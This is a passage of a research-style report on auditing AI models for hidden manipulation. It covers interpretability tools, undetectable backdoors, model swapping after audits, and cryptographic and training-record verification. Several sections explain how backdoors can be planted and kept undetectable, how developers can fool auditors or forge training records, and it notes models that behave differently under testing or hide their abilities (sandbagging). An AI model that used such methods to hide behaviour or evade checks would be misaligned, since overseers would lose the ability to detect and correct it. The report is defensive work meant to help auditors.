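With the weights, auditors can run their own tools instead of relying on the developer's explanations, so the developer can no longer pick whichever method or setting gives a convenient answer. They can also examine the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who can only query a system can't study the model apart from the filters around it. For example, a loan model might approve Black and white applicants at equal rates only because a separate program adjusts its scores afterwards, and a bank could switch that program off.

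Gradients make it easier to search for failures because they show which small change to an input would move the output most, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what to try. Casper and colleagues observe that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of this search. Some estimate the gradient from a large number of queries. In others, attackers run the search on a different, public model and hope the result carries over. Gradient searches are harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but there are approximate methods, which often find gibberish-like prompts that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

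Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning also exposed Cedar, the underperforming model in the sandbagging game. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and reserves the term white-box for access that also lets the auditor choose the loss function, the formula that training minimises.

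The auditor can also change a model's activations directly. In the loan model, a probe might find a direction in the activations that tracks race. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information, but the auditor can push the activations along that direction and see whether the score falls. Similarly, the auditor can use latent-space attacks to search for internal states that produce harmful outputs. Such a state may be easier to find than an input that causes it. However, the auditor may also find states that no real input would produce, so a harmful output found this way doesn't prove a real danger.

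Some of this evidence can be checked without trusting an interpretability tool. If a gradient search finds an application that the loan model handles unfairly, anyone can submit that application to the model and check the result. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because developers can manipulate the model's gradients without changing its decisions on real data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and thorough outside-the-box access, but that these are not sufficient. This requirement is too strong for an audit that finds a problem, because two matched applications with different scores are good evidence of a problem however the auditor found them. The requirement is more plausible for an audit that clears a model.

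### Choosing the tools after the weights are fixed

In most of the manipulation experiments, the developer knew which tool to defeat. An audit can avoid this by having the developer hand over the weights before the auditor chooses the tools, settings, random starting points and test inputs. The developer would then have to prepare for every tool the auditor might use, including tools not yet invented when the model was trained.

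An auditor who has the weights can rerun the analysis with different settings or a different tool. This is the best answer to the manipulation results, but changing the settings helped little in the experiments on LIME, SHAP and feature visualization. Changing the tool helped more, although some manipulations also distorted heatmaps from methods that the developer had not targeted.

If two tools share a weakness, as gradient-based saliency maps do, a manipulation that works against one is likely to work against the other. A second tool should therefore draw on a different kind of evidence.

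Suppose auditors can choose from twenty tools, in five families of four, and tools in the same family share a weakness. Suppose also that a developer has prepared a model that fools every tool in three of the families. If the auditor picks a family at random and uses three tools from it, the model fools all three 60% of the time. The chance falls to 19% if the auditor picks three tools at random from all twenty, and to 10% if the three tools come from different families. These numbers are invented, and they ignore faults that tools miss without manipulation, but they show why variety matters more than the number of tools.

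There is little evidence on how well manipulated models evade tools their developers did not prepare for. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), language models that had learned to defeat probes on their final layer still left faint traces in earlier layers.

An auditor also needs time to develop methods the developer doesn't expect. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators who have three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or adapt old ones. They are then likely to use the standard tools that a developer would expect. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their methods so that readers can interpret the results, but a developer can then prepare its next model for those methods. Auditors could wait until after each audit to publish their methods, but they would still need new methods for the next audit.

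### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

For some kinds of hidden behaviour, the choice of tool makes no difference. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decisions. It then sells loan applicants instructions for altering a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves them. The classifier works as promised on ordinary applications.

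Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two results, which cover different models and differ in what the auditor can see.

The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, an auditor who can only send queries can't find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Having the weights wouldn't help the auditor find such an input, but it might reveal that someone had added a mechanism, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from an auditor who inspects the weights.

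The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output layer. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve; for another, that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables. Under these assumptions, an auditor with the full network and its training data has no efficient way to tell whether the network contains a backdoor, even by inventing new tools after receiving the weights.

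*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must again be random and untrained, and it must compress the input. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses the input enough, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guess whether there is a backdoor.

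| What the auditor has | Models covered | What the proof assumes | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (2022) | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find an input on which the altered and original models differ |
| Weights and training data (2022) | One hidden layer with random, untrained first-layer weights | Lattice problems, or finding faint sparse patterns, are hard | Efficiently distinguish an altered model from an honest one |
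| Weights (2026) | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer and other restrictions | Nothing about hardness | Reliably distinguish the two, even with unlimited computing |

The white-box backdoor from 2022 lets its owner reverse a decision with a small change to the input. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the lattice version, people without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better, so the key gives its owner no special advantage. Their own white-box backdoor lets its owner make a large change to an input that barely affects the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently do anything comparable.

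For the models these theorems cover, an auditor can't certify from the finished weights that nobody holds a secret key for changing the model's decisions. The theorems don't rule out detecting misbehavior on ordinary inputs. An undetectable backdoor has to leave nearly all ordinary decisions unchanged, since a simple accuracy test could otherwise reveal it. If the loan model lowers Black applicants' scores across the board, its ordinary decisions contain evidence of that.

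### Who chose the random numbers

Training combines code, data and random numbers. In both white-box results, the developer can run exactly the agreed code on exactly the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The first layer looks like the same noise whether or not the developer tampered, so the final weights don't reveal the tampering. If the bank had drawn the random numbers itself, the developer could not have planted this kind of backdoor.

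Goldwasser and colleagues note that a developer's proof that it ran the right code on the right data must also cover the random numbers, unless the client or a group of independent servers supplies them. They consider this workable when the developer provides only computing power. It is much harder when the client also relies on the developer's expertise, because the client has no procedure of its own to check the work against.

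Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. An auditor who fine-tuned such a network would notice that it hadn't changed, which would be suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

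### When a defence can succeed

Even if no one can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to notice when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model f and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker then builds an altered model f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which.

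With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on how flexible the class of models is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the hidden behaviour would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

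To detect hidden behaviour, the defender learns what a normal model would do from a small sample of the suspect model's own answers. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a vote on the current input. If the vote disagrees with the model's answer, the defender flags the answer. Rarer behaviour is easier to catch because it is less likely to contaminate the samples.

The result depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered models could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one the tampered version. An adversarial developer may well be able to choose the trigger that is easiest to hide, so the guarantee doesn't transfer directly to an audit.

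Limited computing power makes defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size if it is possible to build one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling.

Looking inside a model can sometimes replace learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree has 1,000 end points and every input is equally likely, fewer than one input in a million reaches an end point 30 or more questions deep. A very rare exception must be deep in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can check how deep the current input goes, which takes no more time than running the tree once.

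Other models are harder to check in this way. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that hides an exception for a single input. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight, so an auditor looking for parts with unusual activity would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on. Neural networks may need similar rewriting before an auditor can learn anything from their internals, and there is no general method for doing it.

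Another defence removes backdoors without looking for them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. To add 40 and 25, you pick a random number, say 13, and use the calculator to work out 40 + 13, then 25 − 13, then the sum of the two results. Each step goes wrong about 15% of the time, so a round of three goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Since that is less than half, if you repeat the round many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

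The method works because the defender asks the model random questions instead of the one whose answer the attacker may have corrupted. The attacker can't corrupt the answers to many random questions without a visible loss of accuracy. The method needs only queries, so an auditor or a bank could use it without the weights. But the correct answers must follow a pattern that lets the defender rebuild one answer from others. The proofs cover cases in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions, such as shallow decision trees. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. The techniques also wouldn't make the loan model fair if the past decisions used as correct answers were biased.

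### How far this applies to large language models

The black-box result covers large language models when they act as classifiers, but the practical white-box results don't cover standard language models. Their proofs require the first layer to stay random, whereas training a language model normally changes every layer. Later work uses obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and even the models without backdoors in that work must contain scrambled circuits. They also cite 2026 work by Choudhary and colleagues on hiding backdoors in already trained image classifiers, so the range of vulnerable models is growing.

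*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contains a result that favours auditors. If the rule that decides when a backdoor activates enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, the model must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

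Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of sixteen numbers. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the altered models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights, and neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance on it.

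Kaneko's defenders received inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Getting these examples would be the difficulty in an audit, because access to the weights doesn't supply them. An existing tool that searches a model for triggers produced good enough examples when the rule required up to eight particular phrases to appear together, but it mostly failed when the rule required ten.

A developer can also avoid the theorem by writing the rule directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their backdoor is meant to stop even an auditor with the weights from finding an input that activates it. This is weaker than undetectability, because the auditor might still notice that the weights contain something unusual.

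The theory doesn't show that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every white-box audit, but it gives auditors no general guarantee of finding one. Christiano and colleagues think a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense without anyone intending it. They suggest that information about how the model was built might help. In their impossibility proof, the defender could easily detect the trigger with the secret key used to build the altered model.

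### Should auditors judge a model by its outputs alone?

In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google was referring to code, but the same argument applies to weights.

For average outcomes on ordinary inputs, behavioural tests should carry more weight than any interpretability report. They measure decisions, which are what harm rejected applicants, rather than features in a hidden layer. Approval rates are also harder to fake than a saliency map, because a developer can only remove a gap in real decisions by changing those decisions.

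Random tests are much weaker evidence about rare inputs. If an auditor tests n random applications and finds no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, up to one application in 1,000 could still fail. A bank that handles a million applications a year could then make up to 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

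Even that bound gives no protection against inputs chosen deliberately rather than at random, such as a doctored application that a customer buys from the developer. The black-box theorem shows that a developer can plant a backdoor for such inputs in any classifier and no efficient set of queries will find it. The auditor sees only the outputs produced during the test, and the harmful ones may come later.

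The developer may also know the test in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can correct a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Fresh, private test cases help against this, but not if the model responds differently whenever it detects a test. Outputs also don't show what a model could do after fine-tuning, which matters when customers can fine-tune it themselves.

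Evidence from a model's internals and evidence from queries are most useful together. Investigators can use the internals to decide what to test, then query the model to confirm a suspected problem. A developer who manipulates the internals can hide clues, but can't easily discredit a clue that the model's decisions confirm.

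## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Checking a clue against a model's decisions is useful only if the auditor queries the model that decides real cases. An auditor might find a race feature in the loan model, confirm it with matched applications and see the company remove it, but Black applicants would gain nothing if the banks were running a different model.

The audited model can differ from the one in use in three ways. The developer may hand over a different model. It may hand over the right weights but run them in a different configuration, for example with a higher cut-off score for approval or, in a chatbot, with different hidden instructions. Or it may update the model in use after the audit.

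Providers may also swap models for reasons other than deceiving auditors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that sell access to language models and describes mostly commercial motives. A provider can save money with a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with less precision, or it may reroute requests when its servers are busy.

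### A leaderboard entry that was not the released model

In April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. Meta had entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the entry ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and users soon noticed that the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. According to AINews, the released model did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

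LMArena said it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's spokesperson called the entry a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the name included the word "Experimental". But nothing told readers that the results didn't apply to the model they could download.

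This doesn't prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but readers who chose the model for its ranking were still misled. People noticed the difference because anyone could try the released model and compare. Loan applicants never see the version that the auditor examined, so they couldn't notice a similar switch.

### Changing the model after the audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyse a company that changes its model after an audit but preserves the answers the auditor recorded. The company first declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor then picks a set of people, asks for the model's decision on each and calculates the gap between two groups' approval rates. Afterwards the company may switch to any model of the declared type that gives the same answers for those people, so the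 auditor can't detect the change by repeating the same questions.

A good set of questions would leave the company little room to change the gap. Godinot and colleagues measure that room as the difference between the largest and smallest gaps that any permitted model could have. They prove that, for a type of model flexible enough to fit any data, this difference is always

2 − (q₁ + q₀),

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. The formula depends on how many people the auditor picks from each group but not on which people, so no questioning strategy can beat random sampling in the same proportions. Suppose the auditor asks about 10% of each group and finds equal approval rates. The company could then approve everyone else in one group and refuse everyone else in the other, which would create a gap of 90 percentage points without changing one recorded answer.

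No bank would go that far, and real models can't fit every possible pattern. But a similar result holds for models that can match any answers on a limited set of questions and still follow another rule accurately on all the rest.

Godinot and colleagues tested 500 settings of four kinds of model, from linear ones to boosted decision trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and census incomes. The auditor could query the model on a tenth of each dataset. They measured each model type's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. Higher capacity gave the company more room to change the gap. On the student and census data, the highest-capacity types came close to the theoretical maximum, while on the defendant data every type had low capacity and the effect was smaller.

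The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity, so an honest company's model would usually be easy to audit. A dishonest company could choose a more flexible type of model, which in most cases lowered the best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiment didn't measure how accurate such a model would be if it also had to keep its audit answers while discriminating against everyone else.

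Random sampling still gives a good estimate of the gap on the day of the audit. Unlike the auditor in the game, a real auditor could also return later with new questions, but the company could change the model again after each visit. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that make compliance easy to check. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, add that regulators must also be able to verify whatever the company discloses. In the game, that would include the declared type of model.

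### A fingerprint of the weights

The simplest protection against swapping in a different model is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the model's weights through a function that produces a short string, called a fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find other weights with the same fingerprint. In some commitments, the fingerprint also reveals nothing about the weights.

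For the loan model, the developer would publish the fingerprint before the auditor chooses its tools. The auditor would compute the fingerprint of the file it received, and each bank would do the same with its own copy. A change to a single weight would produce a mismatch. To detect configuration changes too, the fingerprint has to cover the surrounding code, the cut-off scores and any hidden instructions. Honest updates also change the fingerprint, so the parties need a rule for which updates require a new audit.

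This works if the banks hold the file. If they send applications to the developer's server, the commitment shows which model the developer promised to use, but not which one the server ran.

### Testing a remote service by its answers

An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the promised model, but the text alone is often not enough to tell two models apart. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four language models from those of their quantized versions, but they were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't work well either, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when they detected a test.

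Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how typical each answer is of the promised model, corrects for shifts that honest differences in settings could cause, and counts the answers that still look unusual. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model supplied one answer in ten, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates which model is really answering and what share of requests it handles.

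These tests suit a customer who suspects the developer of substituting a cheaper model. They are much weaker against a small, targeted change. If the developer's server used a version of the loan model that treated only one district differently, almost all of its answers would match the audited model's.

### Running the audit on sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed, encrypted area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run an audit in which the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions:

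1. The auditor and the developer check the chip's signature to confirm that the sealed area is running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data.
3. The sealed program runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties it to fingerprints of the weights, code and data.
4. When a customer later uses the service, another sealed program loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with its own signed statement.

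Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, quantized to 4 bits. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on an ordinary graphics processor. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches a run on the prototype's kind of processor without the sealed area. Adding the sealed area roughly doubles that cost. They expect graphics processors with sealed areas to reduce the overhead to about five times.

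The customer has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. The design also lets a developer have a quantized version audited and then deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the quantized version was made from the full model. This doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so an auditor who needs that assurance should examine the deployed version.

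The prototype ran standard benchmarks, but the auditor's code could just as well include a probe for race.

### Proving that an explanation came from the committed model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, which here are the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to let a developer prove a model's test results while keeping the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LIME explanations.

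In this scheme, a bank first commits to its model and can also commit to LIME's settings. A customer sends an application and a random number. The bank combines this number with a random number it committed to earlier and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies of the application, so the bank can't pick copies that produce a convenient explanation. It then returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. To save computation, the proof only shows that LIME's fitted result is close to the best possible one, rather than repeating the fitting step.

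This prevents a bank from explaining a model other than the one it uses, or rerunning LIME until it gets a result it prefers. But the neural networks that Yadav and colleagues tested had only two layers of 16 units each.

Proofs that a committed model produced a particular output now work for far larger models than before. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive approach that checks only a sampled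 path through the network.

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | One decision and its LIME explanation | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | 13 KB | 0.12 seconds |
| FlashProve | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
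| Sampled path | Part of one computation | 7 billion parameters | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |

The proving time for FlashProve comes from *Maverick* (2026), a rival system for models with public weights, in which the user's device does the checking and the server does no extra work. The speed often given for FlashProve, 110 tokens per second, counts the tokens in the prompt. Solberg notes that each proof checks a single new token by default. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Sable checks every token strictly, but about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

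*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the normal computation, but a provider wouldn't have to prove every reply. If an auditor demanded proofs for a random one in 1,000 stored replies, they would add less than 10% to the normal computation. This would almost certainly catch a provider that used another model for 1% of a million replies, but a provider that did so for only one reply to each of ten chosen customers would escape about 99% of the time.

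FlashProve and Sable both replace the usual arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations, which slightly changes the model. Sable's version of one model predicted the same next token as the standard version at 86.3% of positions. Auditors should therefore run the interpretability tools on the whole-number version, because that is the version the proofs cover.

### A valid proof about a manipulated model

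These methods establish which model the auditor examined or which model gave an answer, but not whether that model is free of manipulation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't stop a developer from training a model to give harmless explanations for biased decisions. If a bank committed to one of the models that Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME, every explanation would attribute the decision to the decoy feature and come with a valid proof. Sealed hardware would likewise sign a misleading visualization, such as a picture of a penguin for a feature that detects rifles.

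Ruling this out requires evidence from before the commitment, such as a proof of how the developer trained the model. A commitment still makes manipulation riskier for the developer. If the auditor or an archive keeps a copy of the committed weights, the developer can't later deny having used them, and an auditor with better tools can examine them years later.

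## Evidence about how a model was trained

To manipulate a model, a developer has to change it, usually during training or shortly afterwards. Heo and colleagues changed the training loss, Slack and colleagues added a detector for artificial records, and Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned a weapon detector for about five minutes. An auditor might find no trace of such changes in the finished weights, but a true record of how the developer made the model would include them.

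Training provenance is verifiable evidence of how a developer built a model. If an auditor can confirm that a given program, data and starting point produce exactly the weights under audit, then nothing else shaped those weights. The auditor can then look for manipulation in the program and data instead of the weights. This is often easier, because an extra term in a loss function takes only a few lines of code, while its effects spread across millions of weights. Provenance also helps against backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can detect, because the known ways to plant them in white-box settings rely on rigged random numbers.

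### What a full record contains

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking rules on large training runs, defines a training transcript as the data, the settings and a series of saved weights. An audit that allows for a dishonest developer needs somewhat more:

- the training data, where they came from, and the order in which the model saw them;
- the code, including the loss function and any filtering of the data;
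- the starting weights and random seeds;
- checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved along the way;
- for models trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), the tasks, the model's attempts and the signals that rewarded them;
- the developer's decisions, such as which versions it discarded and what it changed after noticing a problem.

A developer may train many versions of a model and submit the one that passes the auditor's tool. That version's training transcript would be accurate and contain nothing suspicious, so the auditor could detect the selection only from the records of the discarded versions.

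The auditor could repeat the whole training of a small model, but this is unaffordable for large models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that checked every training run this way would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The technical proposals are therefore designed to check a training record for much less than the training cost.

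### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work that a company had outsourced. Their method has three steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and notes which examples it used between them.
2. The verifier loads one checkpoint and trains it on the examples recorded for the next stretch.
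3. The verifier compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint and accepts the record if the two are close enough.

The two results rarely match exactly because computers round numbers and different chips add long sums in different orders, which changes the last digits. Verifiers therefore tolerate differences that are small relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch of training.

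*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and later work showed that forging a record can take less computing than training the model. Jia and colleagues had argued that it would take at least as much. A forger can choose the starting weights, the data and their order, and can exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences. Fang, Jia and colleagues conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

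Even a robust version of proof-of-learning would address a different problem from the auditor's. It defends against someone who didn't do the training and has less computing power than the training took, whereas the company that sells the loan model did train it and only wants to hide part of what it did.

### Testing whether a model learned from the declared data

Choi and colleagues try to detect when a developer trained a model on one dataset but declares another, however much computing power the developer has. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier combines several tests.

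One of them limits the developer's freedom to invent a history. The developer must derive its random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

Here H computes a fingerprint, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example produces an unrelated seed, so a developer can't adjust a false dataset until it fits an existing model. This should also make it much harder to rig the random numbers for a backdoor. But the developer can still train models with many values of r and keep the one it likes best.

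Another test uses memorization. Just after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, and this advantage slowly fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage by subtracting the model's loss on the example from its average loss on examples it has never seen. If the developer trained on the declared data, this score should jump at the checkpoint right after the example's declared place in training. It doesn't jump if the developer invented checkpoints by blending two real ones, and it drops abruptly if the developer joined the records of two separate runs.

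These new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter language model and found the same memory effect in public models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Large additions can show up as an unusually big change between checkpoints, which the verifier can confirm by repeating that stretch of training. In one experiment, adding 5% computer code to one stretch of ordinary web text was enough to show up. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss modest additions in a few places and small changes to the weights, and so can't detect backdoors. The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*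 (2024) adds that Choi and colleagues tested their defences against single attacks but not combinations.

These gaps matter a great deal for interpretability audits, because the manipulation may be tiny compared with the rest of the training.

### Repeating steps that the developer couldn't predict

A verifier who can repeat only part of the training should choose that part after the developer can no longer change the record. In *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher records a fingerprint of the checkpoints on a public ledger, and a random number generated afterward determines which stretches of training the verifier repeats.

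Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning by an outside company. If k of N training steps are false and the verifier checks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 10 checks among 200 steps, the chance is 41% if ten steps are false, 23% if five are, and 5% if only one is. To have a 90% chance of picking a single false step, the verifier would have to check 180 of the 200. The true odds of detection can be somewhat better, because repeating a step often means starting from an earlier checkpoint and passing through other steps on the way.

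Even an imperfect check of the training record can make a clean report more informative. In the earlier example with 1,000 loan models, if half of the guilty developers manipulated their models, a regulator who saw a clean report could be 87% confident that the developer was innocent. Suppose the check catches 41% of those manipulations and never fails an honest developer. Confidence then rises to 91%, just above the regulator's 90% threshold. If the check catches only 5%, confidence stays at about 87%. The share caught depends as much on how many steps a developer has to falsify as on how many the auditor repeats.

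Xia and colleagues tried to catch more altered training steps by concentrating checks on steps where the loss or the size of the weight update looked unusual. This picked out 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. When it worked, it cut the median audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the setting. With five skipped updates that looked ordinary, the audit took 38% longer than one that chose its checks at random. A developer who knows which signals the auditor watches can also report smoother values for them, so random checks remain important.

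Their prototype audited the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, and separate tests exactly reproduced training steps for models with up to 14 billion parameters. When reproduction is exact, a verifier doesn't have to tolerate differences between the original training and the rerun, which is the tolerance that forgers of proof-of-learning records exploited.

In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues made a language model's entire pretraining run reproducible. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns from general text. They forced every chip to add numbers in the same order and to draw the same random numbers, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained for 80,957 steps. They released all of its data and code, with a checkpoint every 100 steps.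 Training was about five times slower than with standard software. *Verde* (2025), which uses reproducible training to settle disputes about who computed a result correctly, reported an overhead of only 1.6 times for a model of similar size.

Donaghy and colleagues expect many volunteers to check one step each. If volunteers pick steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step, because most later checks would repeat earlier ones. Assigning each volunteer a different step would reduce this to 80,957.

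In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead put a checking program on the developer's own machines. It records a compact summary of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of updates. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 19% longer with the program running. The summaries make it hard to swap the weights between updates. In tests, the system almost always caught undeclared data if there was enough to poison a model and it was spread evenly over the run. A single false update would escape detection about 99% of the time, and ten would all escape about 90% of the time.

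The practical version also assumes that the developer can't copy or alter the checking program, even though it runs on hardware the developer controls. Liu and Sharma state this assumption. It is reasonable for their main purpose, making research results easier to trust, but weak for auditing a company with a strong motive to cheat.

### Proving every step without showing the data

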